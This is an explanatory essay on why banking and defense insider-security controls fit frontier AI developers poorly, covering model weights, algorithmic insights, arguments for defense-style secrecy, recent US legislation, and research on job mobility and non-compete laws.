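# Why insider controls from banking and defense fit frontier AI developers poorly

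## Insider controls in banking and defense, and what they assume

An insider is a person with authorized access to something valuable who could misuse that access, deliberately or carelessly. Banks and defense contractors have spent decades building rules to limit the damage insiders can do. People who worry about AI security now urge frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to copy those rules. But the rules developed in response to particular kinds of harm. A bank clerk who diverts a payment leaves a ledger entry that someone eventually has to reconcile with another record of the same money. When a researcher changes jobs and tells the new employer which training idea worked, perhaps in a five-minute conversation, the disclosure leaves no entry anywhere, and the old company still has everything it had before.

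These controls are usually called personnel security. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer sort them into three groups: checks before an organization trusts someone, such as vetting; checks after it has granted access, such as monitoring; and foundations that support both, such as governance. In a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), they add that most known insiders turned harmful only after they had joined, so even thorough vetting comes too early to catch them. Because many of the field's practices have only a limited basis in evidence, as they concede, a control's long use is weak evidence that it works.

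Banks put most of their effort into monitoring what people do with their access. Defense contractors monitor this too, but the defense system also puts a lot of effort into choosing people and deciding what each of them may see.

### How banks limit their staff

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank regulators agree on common standards, has had principles on operational risk (roughly, the risk of loss when people, processes or systems fail) since 2003. The current version comes from its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements.

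Much of the text on insiders is about segregation of duties, splitting a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it. The concern is that someone with conflicting duties can cause a loss and then hide it. Where a bank cannot separate the duties, the Basel Committee looks for a countermeasure such as dual control, also called two-party authorization, in which a second person must approve a sensitive action before it happens.

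In a wire transfer, one clerk enters the instruction, a colleague with separate credentials releases it, and a back-office employee who did neither compares the bank's ledger with a statement from the other side. A clerk who wants to steal has to recruit a colleague, fool one, or hope that nobody makes the comparison. The Basel Committee lists this comparison, called reconciliation, among the traditional controls. It also lists a subtler one, which is to investigate unusually high returns from a supposedly low-risk trading desk, because the profit may be a sign that a control has broken down.

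Banks use mandatory leave as a backstop, with someone else doing the employee's job during the absence so that hidden misconduct comes to light. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) was sent to banks after illegal activity had caused some large trading losses, and it is still in force, with a small revision in October 2025. It says that people in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfer, should stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The reasoning is that most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. A trader with a hidden loss, for example, has to keep rolling it forward and be there when somebody queries a statement.

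The details of the guidance show how much the method depends on the nature of the work:

- The absence has to last long enough for every pending transaction to clear.
- Another employee has to process the absent person's daily work, which the Federal Reserve treats as the most important part.
- The bank cuts off remote access, and colleagues may not carry out instructions from the person on leave.
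- A small bank can rotate assignments instead. A manager who grants an exception should document it and let the internal auditors know.

The Federal Reserve also warns banks against relying on any single control to prevent fraud.

The state backs a bank's insider controls. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* refers examiners to the laws on embezzlement, willful misapplication of funds and false entries. Directors who neglect their duties can face removal, civil penalties or prosecution. On each visit, examiners collect a list of the embezzlements, thefts and "mysterious disappearances" since the last one, which the chief executive or the auditor must sign. A bank can draw up this list only if it can tell when something is missing.

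### How defense contractors limit theirs

A defense contractor's most sensitive information usually belongs to the government, which also sets the rules for protecting it. The rules for contractors are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which anyone can read in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Access starts with a security clearance, a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information.

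1. The employee proves US citizenship with original or certified documents and completes a government questionnaire.
2. The contractor's security officer checks that the questionnaire is complete, and may use the answers for nothing else.
3. The government investigates the person and decides.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. Anyone who refuses gets no access, and the contractor reports the refusal.
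5. The government goes on reviewing the person for as long as the access lasts, a practice now known as continuous vetting.

*The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a fact sheet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), explains that officials decide on a security clearance by weighing all reliable information about a person, favorable and unfavorable, past and present. They count doubt against the applicant and apply a single set of criteria, which the Security Executive Agent, the authority for clearance policy across the US government, put into effect in 2017. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* page lists the 13 headings the criteria fall under, among them foreign influence, finances, alcohol and outside activities.

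Citizenship is close to a hard requirement. Non-citizens can get limited access only in rare cases, when a specific contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. Even then, they cannot access top secret material.

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to a particular secret. The person who holds the secret must also decide that the recipient has a need-to-know, which the eCFR ties to tasks essential to a classified contract or program. Compartmentalization restricts access further by dividing secrets into groups so that few people know all of them. A "special access program", for instance, adds protection beyond what the ordinary classification levels require, and only a senior official with delegated authority can create one. Intelligence about sources and methods has its own formal control systems.

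These controls all depend on labels. Only government officials with written authority can initially classify information. Anyone who later paraphrases or restates that information in a new document must mark the new document to match.

Contractors then keep the marked material in secure rooms and buildings. According to the eCFR, staff with a legitimate reason to carry classified material out need authorization, and contractors must post notices at entrances and exits warning people that they may be inspected. Consultants generally may see classified information only on the premises of the contractor that hired them.

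Under prepublication review, an employer or the government checks what staff plan to publish or say in public. Intelligence officers accept this review as a condition of access, and the obligation continues after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced it against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. The government won the book's proceeds even though it had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified. Criminal law covers the worse breaches. Under the Espionage Act, a person who passes national defense information to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years.

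### What the controls take for granted

Ledgers and labels depend on several of the same conditions, despite looking very different. Copying the rules does not automatically create any of those conditions.

These controls assume an asset that its owner can count or label. A bank can count its money, and although a defense contractor cannot count secrets in the same way, it can track marked documents. The defense rules also cover unwritten knowledge. Their definition of information includes any knowledge that a person can communicate, so it covers an engineer's memory as well as the engineer's notebook. One category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design of atomic weapons until officials declassify it. The defense system thus partly addresses secrets that exist only in someone's head, because the government defines a restricted subject in advance and people who work on that subject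 know it is restricted. A private company can write "confidential" on its research plans, but it cannot restrict a subject with that kind of legal force.

Insider controls in banking and defense assume that jobs are standard enough for one person to stand in for another. Wire transfer clerks follow written procedures, so a substitute can take over and notice within days that something looks odd. Segregation of duties likewise requires a task that can be divided into known steps. Need-to-know relies on a contract that describes the work, so that somebody can judge ahead of time what the work calls for. That judgment is much harder to make for a project whose purpose is to find out what works.

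Insider controls in banking and defense assume that misuse leaves a trace. Money that leaves one account turns up in another, and a document that leaves a secure building has to go through a door. The assumption is weaker in defense than in banking, because a bag search can't stop a spy from memorizing secrets. This helps explain why defense invests heavily in vetting, since an organization that can't detect theft tries to pick people who won't steal. Misuse at AI developers also leaves weak traces, which is part of why defense controls appeal to them.

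These controls assume that the state backs them. Bank staff answer to criminal law as well as to their managers, and cleared staff answer directly to the government. A private company that imposed the same rules itself would have to rely on contracts, its power to fire people, and trade secret law. (A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.) Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the US, but the company has to show that what was taken was legally a secret and not just the skill of an experienced employee.

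When an employee leaves a bank, the bank revokes their credentials, which removes most of the danger. Defense staff still know the secrets after they leave, so their duty of secrecy has to outlast the job. It can, because their nondisclosure agreement is with the US government and not the contractor. When cleared engineers change jobs, the government generally accepts their earlier background investigation, and they owe secrecy to the same party as before. They stay within one system, where the government owns the secrets, but a researcher who moves between two AI developers takes one company's knowledge to its competitor.

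### What a frontier AI developer has to protect

A frontier AI developer has at least four kinds of asset to protect: model weights, algorithmic insights, data and plans. The data include text and other training material that the company has gathered and cleaned. The plans include which model to train next and when to release it. Data are mostly like other files, and plans are like ordinary business secrets that go stale. Weights and insights are harder to compare with each other.

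Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Nobody can memorize that much data, and smuggling it out takes some effort. The company can keep the weights on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops, log every access, and require a second person to approve any transfer. These controls resemble the ones a bank uses for its vault, and they suit weights reasonably well.

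An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build, and that may exist only in someone's head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, sort insights by the stage at which they apply:

- Some concern the initial training of a model, for example its architecture or a new way of cleaning data at scale.
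- Some apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it.
- Others make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or get better answers out of it.

These techniques are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance by half about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

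How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its size. A new tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and no one carries that out in memory. It would be convenient if the valuable insights were also the bulky ones, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its core mechanism is so compact that participants in RAND's expert workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (In the event, its inventors at Google simply published it.)

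The number of people who know an insight also matters. A small group can keep some techniques to itself. Many others are useless until engineers build them into the code and operations staff run them, and executives may see them on slides. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Each form can be stolen in a different way, so locking down the code does not stop someone from describing the recipe in conversation.

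Outsiders can also work out some insights from a model's published results, answers or speed, and discover others independently. So when a rival starts using a technique, the company that had it first often can't tell whether an insider leaked it. A bank that finds money missing may not know who took it, but it knows there is something to investigate.

Weights and insights also differ in what a thief gains. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the recipient trains from then on, provided the recipient has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A departing researcher's next employer often has these resources, because it is very likely to be another AI developer, the kind of organization best placed to use what the researcher remembers. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a company that protects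 its insights carefully but leaves its weights exposed has not fully protected either.

The way research teams work spreads insights further. People who develop training methods often need broad access within the team because they have to implement, test and adjust their ideas. They also need to combine findings from several areas, which is harder when access to those areas is separated. Code is stored on individual machines and in shared tools, and researchers work at home, in coworking spaces and at conferences. AI systems add a newer route, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show users restricted material they weren't meant to see.

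RAND asked 20 experts in security and AI research about the threats, in and around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Participants repeatedly placed human sources at the top of their concerns, including staff who accidentally reveal something in conversation or in a conference talk. They also judged that former employees could be exploited by even the weakest adversary in RAND's scheme, roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of $1,000. These are the opinions of 20 people, so they are weak evidence of how often such leaks happen. But they suggest that a program designed mainly to catch deliberate thieves would miss a good part of the problem.

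### Where the fit is poor

The table below pairs each control with its main assumption and the feature of AI developers that strains that assumption. It mainly concerns insights. For weights, the mismatch would be much milder in several rows.

| Control | What it assumes | What strains it at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | The task divides into standard steps | One small team may devise, run and judge an experiment |
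| Two-party authorization | The sensitive act goes through a system that can block it | A conversation needs nobody's approval |
| Mandatory leave | Misconduct needs upkeep, and a substitute can do the job | A leak can be over in minutes, and few colleagues can take over the work |
| Transaction records | Misuse changes a balance somewhere | The company still has the idea after someone passes it on |
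| Security clearance | The state does the vetting, mostly of its own citizens | Companies cannot grant clearances, and many researchers are foreign nationals |
| Need-to-know | Managers can tell in advance what a job requires | Researchers find out what they need as they go |
| Compartments | Secrets divide cleanly into groups | Progress often comes from combining ideas across projects |
| Secure rooms | The secret sits in material that has to pass a door | People carry insights in their heads and work in many places |
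| Prepublication review | Staff accept silence as part of the job | Researchers build careers on papers and talks |
| Criminal penalties | The law defines the secret, and the duty follows the person | Staff move to rivals, and California law voids most non-compete agreements |

(A non-compete agreement is a contract that bars an employee from joining or starting a rival for a time after leaving.)

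People who accept much of this still disagree about what AI developers should do. Some think developers should adopt defense-style secrecy anyway and change how they work to make it possible, because the secrets matter too much to national security to leave with ordinary companies. Others think the movement of people and the open exchange of ideas are worth more than the secrets lost through them, so developers should accept a fair amount of leakage. A third group thinks controls should depend on the asset and the adversary, as in RAND's five security levels for insights, with the harshest measures only for secrets that a developer needs to keep from a highly capable state.

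## The view that AI developers should adopt defense-style secrecy

The best-known case for defense-style secrecy at AI developers is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had recently fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security.

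The other leading advocates are Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. They and a colleague wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024), an action plan for the State Department to review, with a disclaimer that the views were their own. The brothers then spent a year on a second study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), and interviewed more than 100 people for it, including researchers, executives and former intelligence officers.

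### The argument

The argument starts from the value of algorithmic insights. Aschenbrenner, too, assumed that efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, two years of insights equal a tenfold increase in computing power, and four years equal a hundredfold increase. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on AI chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can sometimes make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

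Aschenbrenner therefore held the unusual view that insights need strong protection years before weights do. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he began writing, would not have helped China much. But researchers were already working out the methods that would produce much more capable systems later, and he thought those methods were leaking.

The calculation assumes that rivals would not find the same insights themselves, but Harris and Harris's own example makes this look doubtful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek combined, and then published, three fairly simple techniques that by Harris and Harris's account made its training more than ten times as efficient. So a few compact ideas can be very valuable, but a Chinese company can also develop them without espionage.

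Advocates of this secrecy also claim that states will try hard to steal AI developers' secrets. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, though he thought the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped its importance. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the most capable agencies' hacking organizations have more than 1,000 staff. One critic replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* that talking about AI this way helps create the dangerous rivalry it describes. That seems a fair worry about the most extreme measures, but it is less of a reason to tolerate ordinary industrial espionage, which happens anyway.

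Aschenbrenner then argues that no company can hold off a determined state alone. A company can't threaten leakers with prison under secrecy law or investigate staff as the government does, and it knows much less than the National Security Agency (NSA) about how states attack. A security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI system if that were its first priority. The expert thought it would take something like a government project to get the odds below 10%. This estimate comes from one unnamed person and covers only the theft of weights.

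Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that other fields have kept research secret and still moved fast. His commercial example is quantitative trading, where people told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage, yet firms keep their secrets. He doesn't explain how. Trading firms are known for long non-compete agreements, which a developer in California generally can't enforce, so the example is weaker support for secrecy under California law than for secrecy in general.

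Aschenbrenner's historical example is nuclear fission research before the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and had no published American result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed the German bomb. The episode shows that scientists who hated secrecy could accept it when they saw the stakes. However, withholding a paper is easier than stopping thousands of employees from talking or changing jobs.

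If all this is right, the present culture of AI developers is a choice, and they could choose differently. Aschenbrenner wanted the following for the most advanced work:

- Researchers would work in secure rooms of the kind intelligence agencies use.
- They would need security clearances, and would face integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".
- Developers would divide information rigidly between groups.
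- Running any code would need approval from more than one person.

Harris and Harris would add detailed questions about family and travel, and reviews of personal phones and laptops.

### What they say about current practice

Most of the evidence is testimony, much of it anonymous. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people for its first study, which ended in early 2024. Insiders told Gladstone during that study that nation-states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher repeated a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies took everything it made.

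The brothers gave The Washington Times (2024) more everyday examples, such as staff working on laptops at Starbucks. They also described a security official at one developer who thought Chinese theft was not a problem because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. That account reached the newspaper third-hand. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The brothers are right that a competent thief would not advertise the theft. But if similar Chinese models suggest theft and dissimilar ones prove nothing, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a developer is secure.

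Aschenbrenner wrote the same month that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with essentially no background checks or internal barriers. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the most secure developer, rated itself level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

These accounts are now more than two years old, and OpenAI has since compartmentalized some of its research. In April 2025, Harris and Harris reported that most US developers had improved their security "somewhat", though not enough to stop a state. They still judged every leading American developer "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese government and advised readers to assume that China knew all of their algorithmic secrets, but they had no specific information about which Chinese companies had received those secrets. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a flaw that would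 have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. He said that it went unfixed for months and that he did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed it.

A month later, Lisa Thiergart (2025) gave a somewhat more favorable estimate in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US developers to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. She used the scale from RAND's 2024 report on weights, which runs from SL1 (enough to stop amateurs) to SL5 (enough to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state). RAND's later levels for insights are a separate scale. Thiergart put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She stressed that this was her own impression and that nobody states such figures publicly.

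None of this evidence is a measurement, which might come from outside testers trying to extract a planted secret from several developers, or from an audit of who can open which files. The firmest public evidence is a single criminal case, in which a jury in 2026 convicted a former Google engineer of stealing information about the company's AI work. According to the indictment, the engineer evaded immediate detection by pasting source files into a notes application and turning the notes into PDFs. The case is good evidence that one well-resourced company missed a simple method of copying files, but it doesn't show how often people pass on ideas in conversation.

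### What officials and legislators have asked for

US legislators have taken up the concern but have asked for much less than Aschenbrenner did. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a 2025 bill (text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation), would have the NSA write a security "playbook". The playbook would have to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including personnel vetting and clearance decisions. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version in November 2025, according to FedScoop.

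Part of the idea became law the next month, in the annual defense policy act. Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to Lawfare. Section 1513 goes further for companies that sell to the military, requiring the Defense Department to write a security framework that covers insider threats and apply it to AI contractors. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. They expect it to favor speed because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo contains the phrase "speed wins".

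In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the chief executives of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and which roles, if any, are closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) presented the letters as a sign that lawmakers were looking at insider access as well as hacking. On Fox, Banks also described a proposal to require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats.

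The letters concentrate on weights and mention insights only in passing, whereas Aschenbrenner treats insights as more urgent. The letters' evidence is also less independent than it looks. The senators cite an April 2025 report whose findings match Gladstone's. An August 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, relies on Gladstone too. It also describes developers' security as "swiss cheese", a phrase Aschenbrenner had quoted from the investor Marc Andreessen a year earlier. Agreement among documents that draw on the same interviews adds little to the evidence from those interviews.

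### Does "fits poorly" mean "cannot work"?

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, which are files that a developer can lock up. The claim that only a state can stop a state also rests mainly on evidence about weights. Protecting them could still be expensive. Harris and Harris report that teams studying whether existing data centers could meet the necessary standard had provisionally concluded that they could not, so developers would need new ones.

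For insights, the controls face different obstacles, and it helps to separate them.

A developer could adopt some controls now but is unwilling to accept their drawbacks. It could move sensitive work into secure rooms, forbid talks, or cut the number of people who know a technique. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a developer need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. He gave no source for this figure, and a researcher may need details of several breakthroughs at once, so restricting access could exclude fewer people than the figure suggests. But he was right that habits can change quickly. By his account, the field published nearly everything until a couple of years before he wrote, and by 2024 the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances.

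Other controls, such as security clearances, need legal powers that companies lack. Harris and Harris propose an executive order that would let developers hire and fire based on government-certified background checks, though they expect constitutional obstacles. They would not simply copy the existing clearance system, because they consider top secret clearances too slow and so many of the best researchers come from abroad. They would greatly expand the limited access that non-citizens can now get only in rare cases.

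Even governments struggle to stop staff from passing on what they know. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that senators had called the vetting of Chinese scientists at US national laboratories insufficient and wanted to end the scientists' access after past losses of nuclear secrets. Insider controls also do not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee in written testimony that distillation efforts by Chinese developers were increasingly common and sophisticated.

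Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether secrecy is worth the slower progress. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown might be bad for one company competing with others but would be good for the country, because progress at 90% speed is better than a lead that is immediately lost to leaks.

Whether this works depends on how much secrecy slows American developers and how fast rivals would move without stolen insights. Suppose the two sides start level, and the rival, without stolen insights, advances at half the speed American developers would reach with no extra security. If secrecy is perfect and slows the Americans by 10%, they are about ten months of progress ahead after two years. If it slows them by 40%, they are ahead by a little over two months. If the rival can manage 90% of American speed unaided, even a 10% slowdown leaves the Americans with no lead.

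Nobody has measured either number, and people who share Aschenbrenner's fears expect a larger slowdown than his 10%. The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that developers are far from able to resist a state, but predicts that getting there would slow research "a lot". Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would reduce productivity too much, and that the industry needs new methods of vetting. Harris and Harris accept that strict controls would slow research, and want subsidized tools to make secure work less awkward.

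### Would the researchers stay?

One objection is that an open, informal culture helps attract researchers to AI developers. If a developer moves them to a remote site and inspects their phones, the best may leave, which would make the secrets it protects less valuable.

Harris and Harris reply that many of these researchers regard their work as "a calling rather than a job". The brothers suspect that researchers who believe they are at a turning point in history will put up with a lot of inconvenience to avoid being left behind. This is plausible for some people, and Fermi's change of mind is a small precedent. But it is only a suspicion, and Thiergart's impression is that none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert.

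The reply is much stronger if every developer adopts the rules together. If researchers can do the same work at a rival without surveillance, they can follow their calling without the inconvenience, so a developer that acts alone may lose staff and, with them, the insights it was trying to protect. This is a large part of why supporters of the view want the government involved. If the rules covered every American developer, researchers couldn't avoid them by joining a domestic rival, though they could still go abroad or leave the field.

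## The view that mobility and openness are worth more than the secrets they cost

Some people see researchers' freedom to join a domestic rival as one of the reasons American technology companies became so strong, while advocates of defense-style secrecy see it as a leak that the government should help close. When an engineer changes jobs, the old employer loses exclusive use of some knowledge, but the new employer can combine that knowledge with its own. After thousands of such moves, the whole industry may be inventing faster than it would have if companies had kept their knowledge secret. If so, the poor fit between insider controls and AI developers is a reason to leave out many of the controls and accept some leakage.

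Most of the evidence comes from computer companies and patent records. It is fairly good evidence about employment law but much weaker evidence about secrets a hostile state wants to steal.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The argument usually starts with a comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, restated the case from her 1994 book on the two regions. Both grew up around universities and postwar military spending, and in 1975 they had roughly the same number of technology jobs. Over the next 15 years, Silicon Valley firms added about 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as Route 128. By 1990, Silicon Valley had 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies and Route 128 had four.

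Saxenian attributed the difference to how companies dealt with each other and with their staff. The big Route 128 firms made most things in-house and rewarded secrecy and loyalty. The largest, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), typically treated departing employees as pariahs. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often and kept talking to former colleagues at other companies.

Her comparison of two engineering workstation makers is the most relevant part for AI developers. Apollo, in Massachusetts, brought out its workstation in 1980 and by most accounts had the better product. It kept its design proprietary and made its own central processor. Sun, which started in Silicon Valley two years later, gave its specifications to suppliers and competitors and bought nearly all its components from other firms. Anyone could copy a Sun machine, but by the time a competitor had taken one apart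 and built a factory to imitate it, Sun was selling the next generation. Sun introduced four generations in its first five years. By 1989 it led the industry, and Apollo had fallen to fourth place.

Sun is about the best example of a company protecting its lead with speed rather than secrecy. This worked partly because copying hardware was slow. A rival AI developer that learns a training technique needs computing power and capable engineers but not a factory, so the original developer's head start could be much shorter than Sun's.

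Saxenian considered other explanations for the gap between the regions. Office space and wages cost more in Silicon Valley, taxes were about the same, and the Massachusetts downturn began in 1984, while military contracts there were still growing. But the two regions also differed in many other ways. Route 128 relied heavily on minicomputers, which were losing customers to workstations and personal computers, and more job-hopping might not have prevented its decline.

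Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted most of Saxenian's account but thought the difference in culture needed explaining. Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, pointed out that Massachusetts enforced non-compete agreements and California did not. California's rule dates from the 1870s, so it was not designed for the technology industry. Early Silicon Valley employers sued people who left and came to accept job-hopping only after the lawsuits failed, which suggests that the law shaped the culture.

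Gilson explains why this helped the region by distinguishing information, which can be sent anywhere in a document, from tacit knowledge, which is the skill and experience needed to make an idea work. Tacit knowledge spreads best when the person who has it changes jobs. It includes knowing what fails. An engineer who has spent months on an approach that failed can hardly avoid steering a new employer away from it.

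### Why one company would still choose secrecy

Leakage can benefit a region while harming the company whose secrets leak. In the early 1980s, DEC's research laboratory in Palo Alto developed advanced processor and software technology. Headquarters in Massachusetts largely ignored the work, and insiders told Saxenian that it did more for Silicon Valley companies such as Sun than for DEC.

Gilson therefore didn't expect companies to choose openness voluntarily. Suppose five developers each find ten useful techniques a year, with no overlap, and half of each developer's techniques reach each of the other four. Every developer then has 30 techniques, its own ten plus five from each rival. If one developer stops its own leaks, it still has 30, while the others drop to 25. So each would like to stop its own leaks, but if all five succeed, each is left with ten.

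Gilson argues that California law kept companies out of this trap by making it hard for any of them to keep staff. So if an AI developer's executives want tighter secrecy, that is evidence that secrecy would benefit the developer, but only weak evidence that the industry or the country would gain.

The example leaves out incentives. A company that expects to lose half its techniques may spend less on finding them, which is the standard economic argument for strong protection of secrets. Gilson replied that companies were always free to move their research out of California, and that those moving work away seemed to be moving manufacturing. He also noted that the Swiss drug company Novartis had just chosen California for a $250 million genomics institute. He called the Novartis example casual evidence, and it is weak because Novartis already had a large agreement with the research center next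 to the site.

Gilson thought the balance between spillovers and incentives could differ from one industry to another, and he did not recommend that every state copy California. People who cite Silicon Valley as proof that AI developers should tolerate leaks are claiming more than he did.

### What later studies of job mobility found

Comparing two regions can't separate the effects of law from those of culture, so economists looked for better tests. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly survey data on job changes in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in other Californian computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which fits Gilson's theory about state law. Outside the computer industry, though,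 Californians didn't change employers more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation. The study confirms that Silicon Valley's computer workers changed jobs unusually often, but as Fallick and his colleagues acknowledged, it has no direct evidence that the law was the cause.

Michigan's case is closer to an experiment. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the ban, apparently without anyone noticing. A lawyer who practiced there at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it," and the legislative analysis, which runs to more than 20 pages, does not list non-competes as a reason for the bill.

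In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who were active before Michigan began enforcing non-competes, either in Michigan or in states that continued to refuse enforcement. They counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. In this draft of the study, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the comparison states. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow fields and for inventors whose work built mainly on their own employer's patents. The published version reports the same pattern.

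This is good evidence that enforceable non-competes keep people in place, and they seem to most affect specialists like frontier AI researchers. However, job changes in Michigan didn't fall in absolute terms after 1985. They fell only relative to other states, where they kept rising. The study also provides very little evidence about innovation. Michigan's patenting stayed close to the level predicted from the comparison states until about 1995, and the gap that opened then partly reflects a boom in California.

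Three of the same researchers and a colleague then studied who left the state. According to CBS News, they concluded that strict enforcement was driving away the most productive and collaborative inventors. An AI developer that imposed harsh rules on its staff would have reason to worry about the same effect.

### Does less movement mean less invention?

Two recent studies address innovation directly, and both use many changes in state law instead of one. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in each state from 1991 to 2014. They then compared patenting in states whose rules changed, mostly through court decisions, with patenting in states whose rules did not. They gave more weight to patents that later patents often cited.

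An average-sized tightening of the rules reduced patenting by 16–18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. The most important patents fell by at least as much as the ordinary ones.

Companies invested more in research and other intangible assets when they could hold on to their staff, so the standard argument for protecting secrets is right about incentives. But the extra spending didn't make up for what companies lost when people stopped moving between them. Patents that drew on other American companies' work fell about twice as much as patents that did not, which is consistent with companies losing knowledge from elsewhere.

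To check whether the inventions had simply moved to another state, Johnson and colleagues looked at whole fields of technology across the country. Fields concentrated in states that tightened their rules produced fewer patents overall, and the estimates imply that patents in a typical field would fall by about 23% if every state tightened its rules.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reached a similar conclusion. In a later article, Reinmuth and Rockall put the fall in corporate patenting at about 14% within five years of a typical tightening. Some of their other estimates bear more closely on AI:

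- In young fields of technology, patenting fell by 32%, compared with about 13% in older ones.
- Among companies that had ever received venture capital, it fell by about 23%.
- The share of inventors changing employers fell by 31%, and by 64% at venture-backed firms.

The two studies agree on the main result, but they aren't fully independent because both use the same legal scholar's scores for state laws. They also disagree on some details. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter rules reduced the formation of new businesses, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little sign of this. Reinmuth and Rockall also found little extra migration between states, which fits poorly with the brain drain reported from Michigan.

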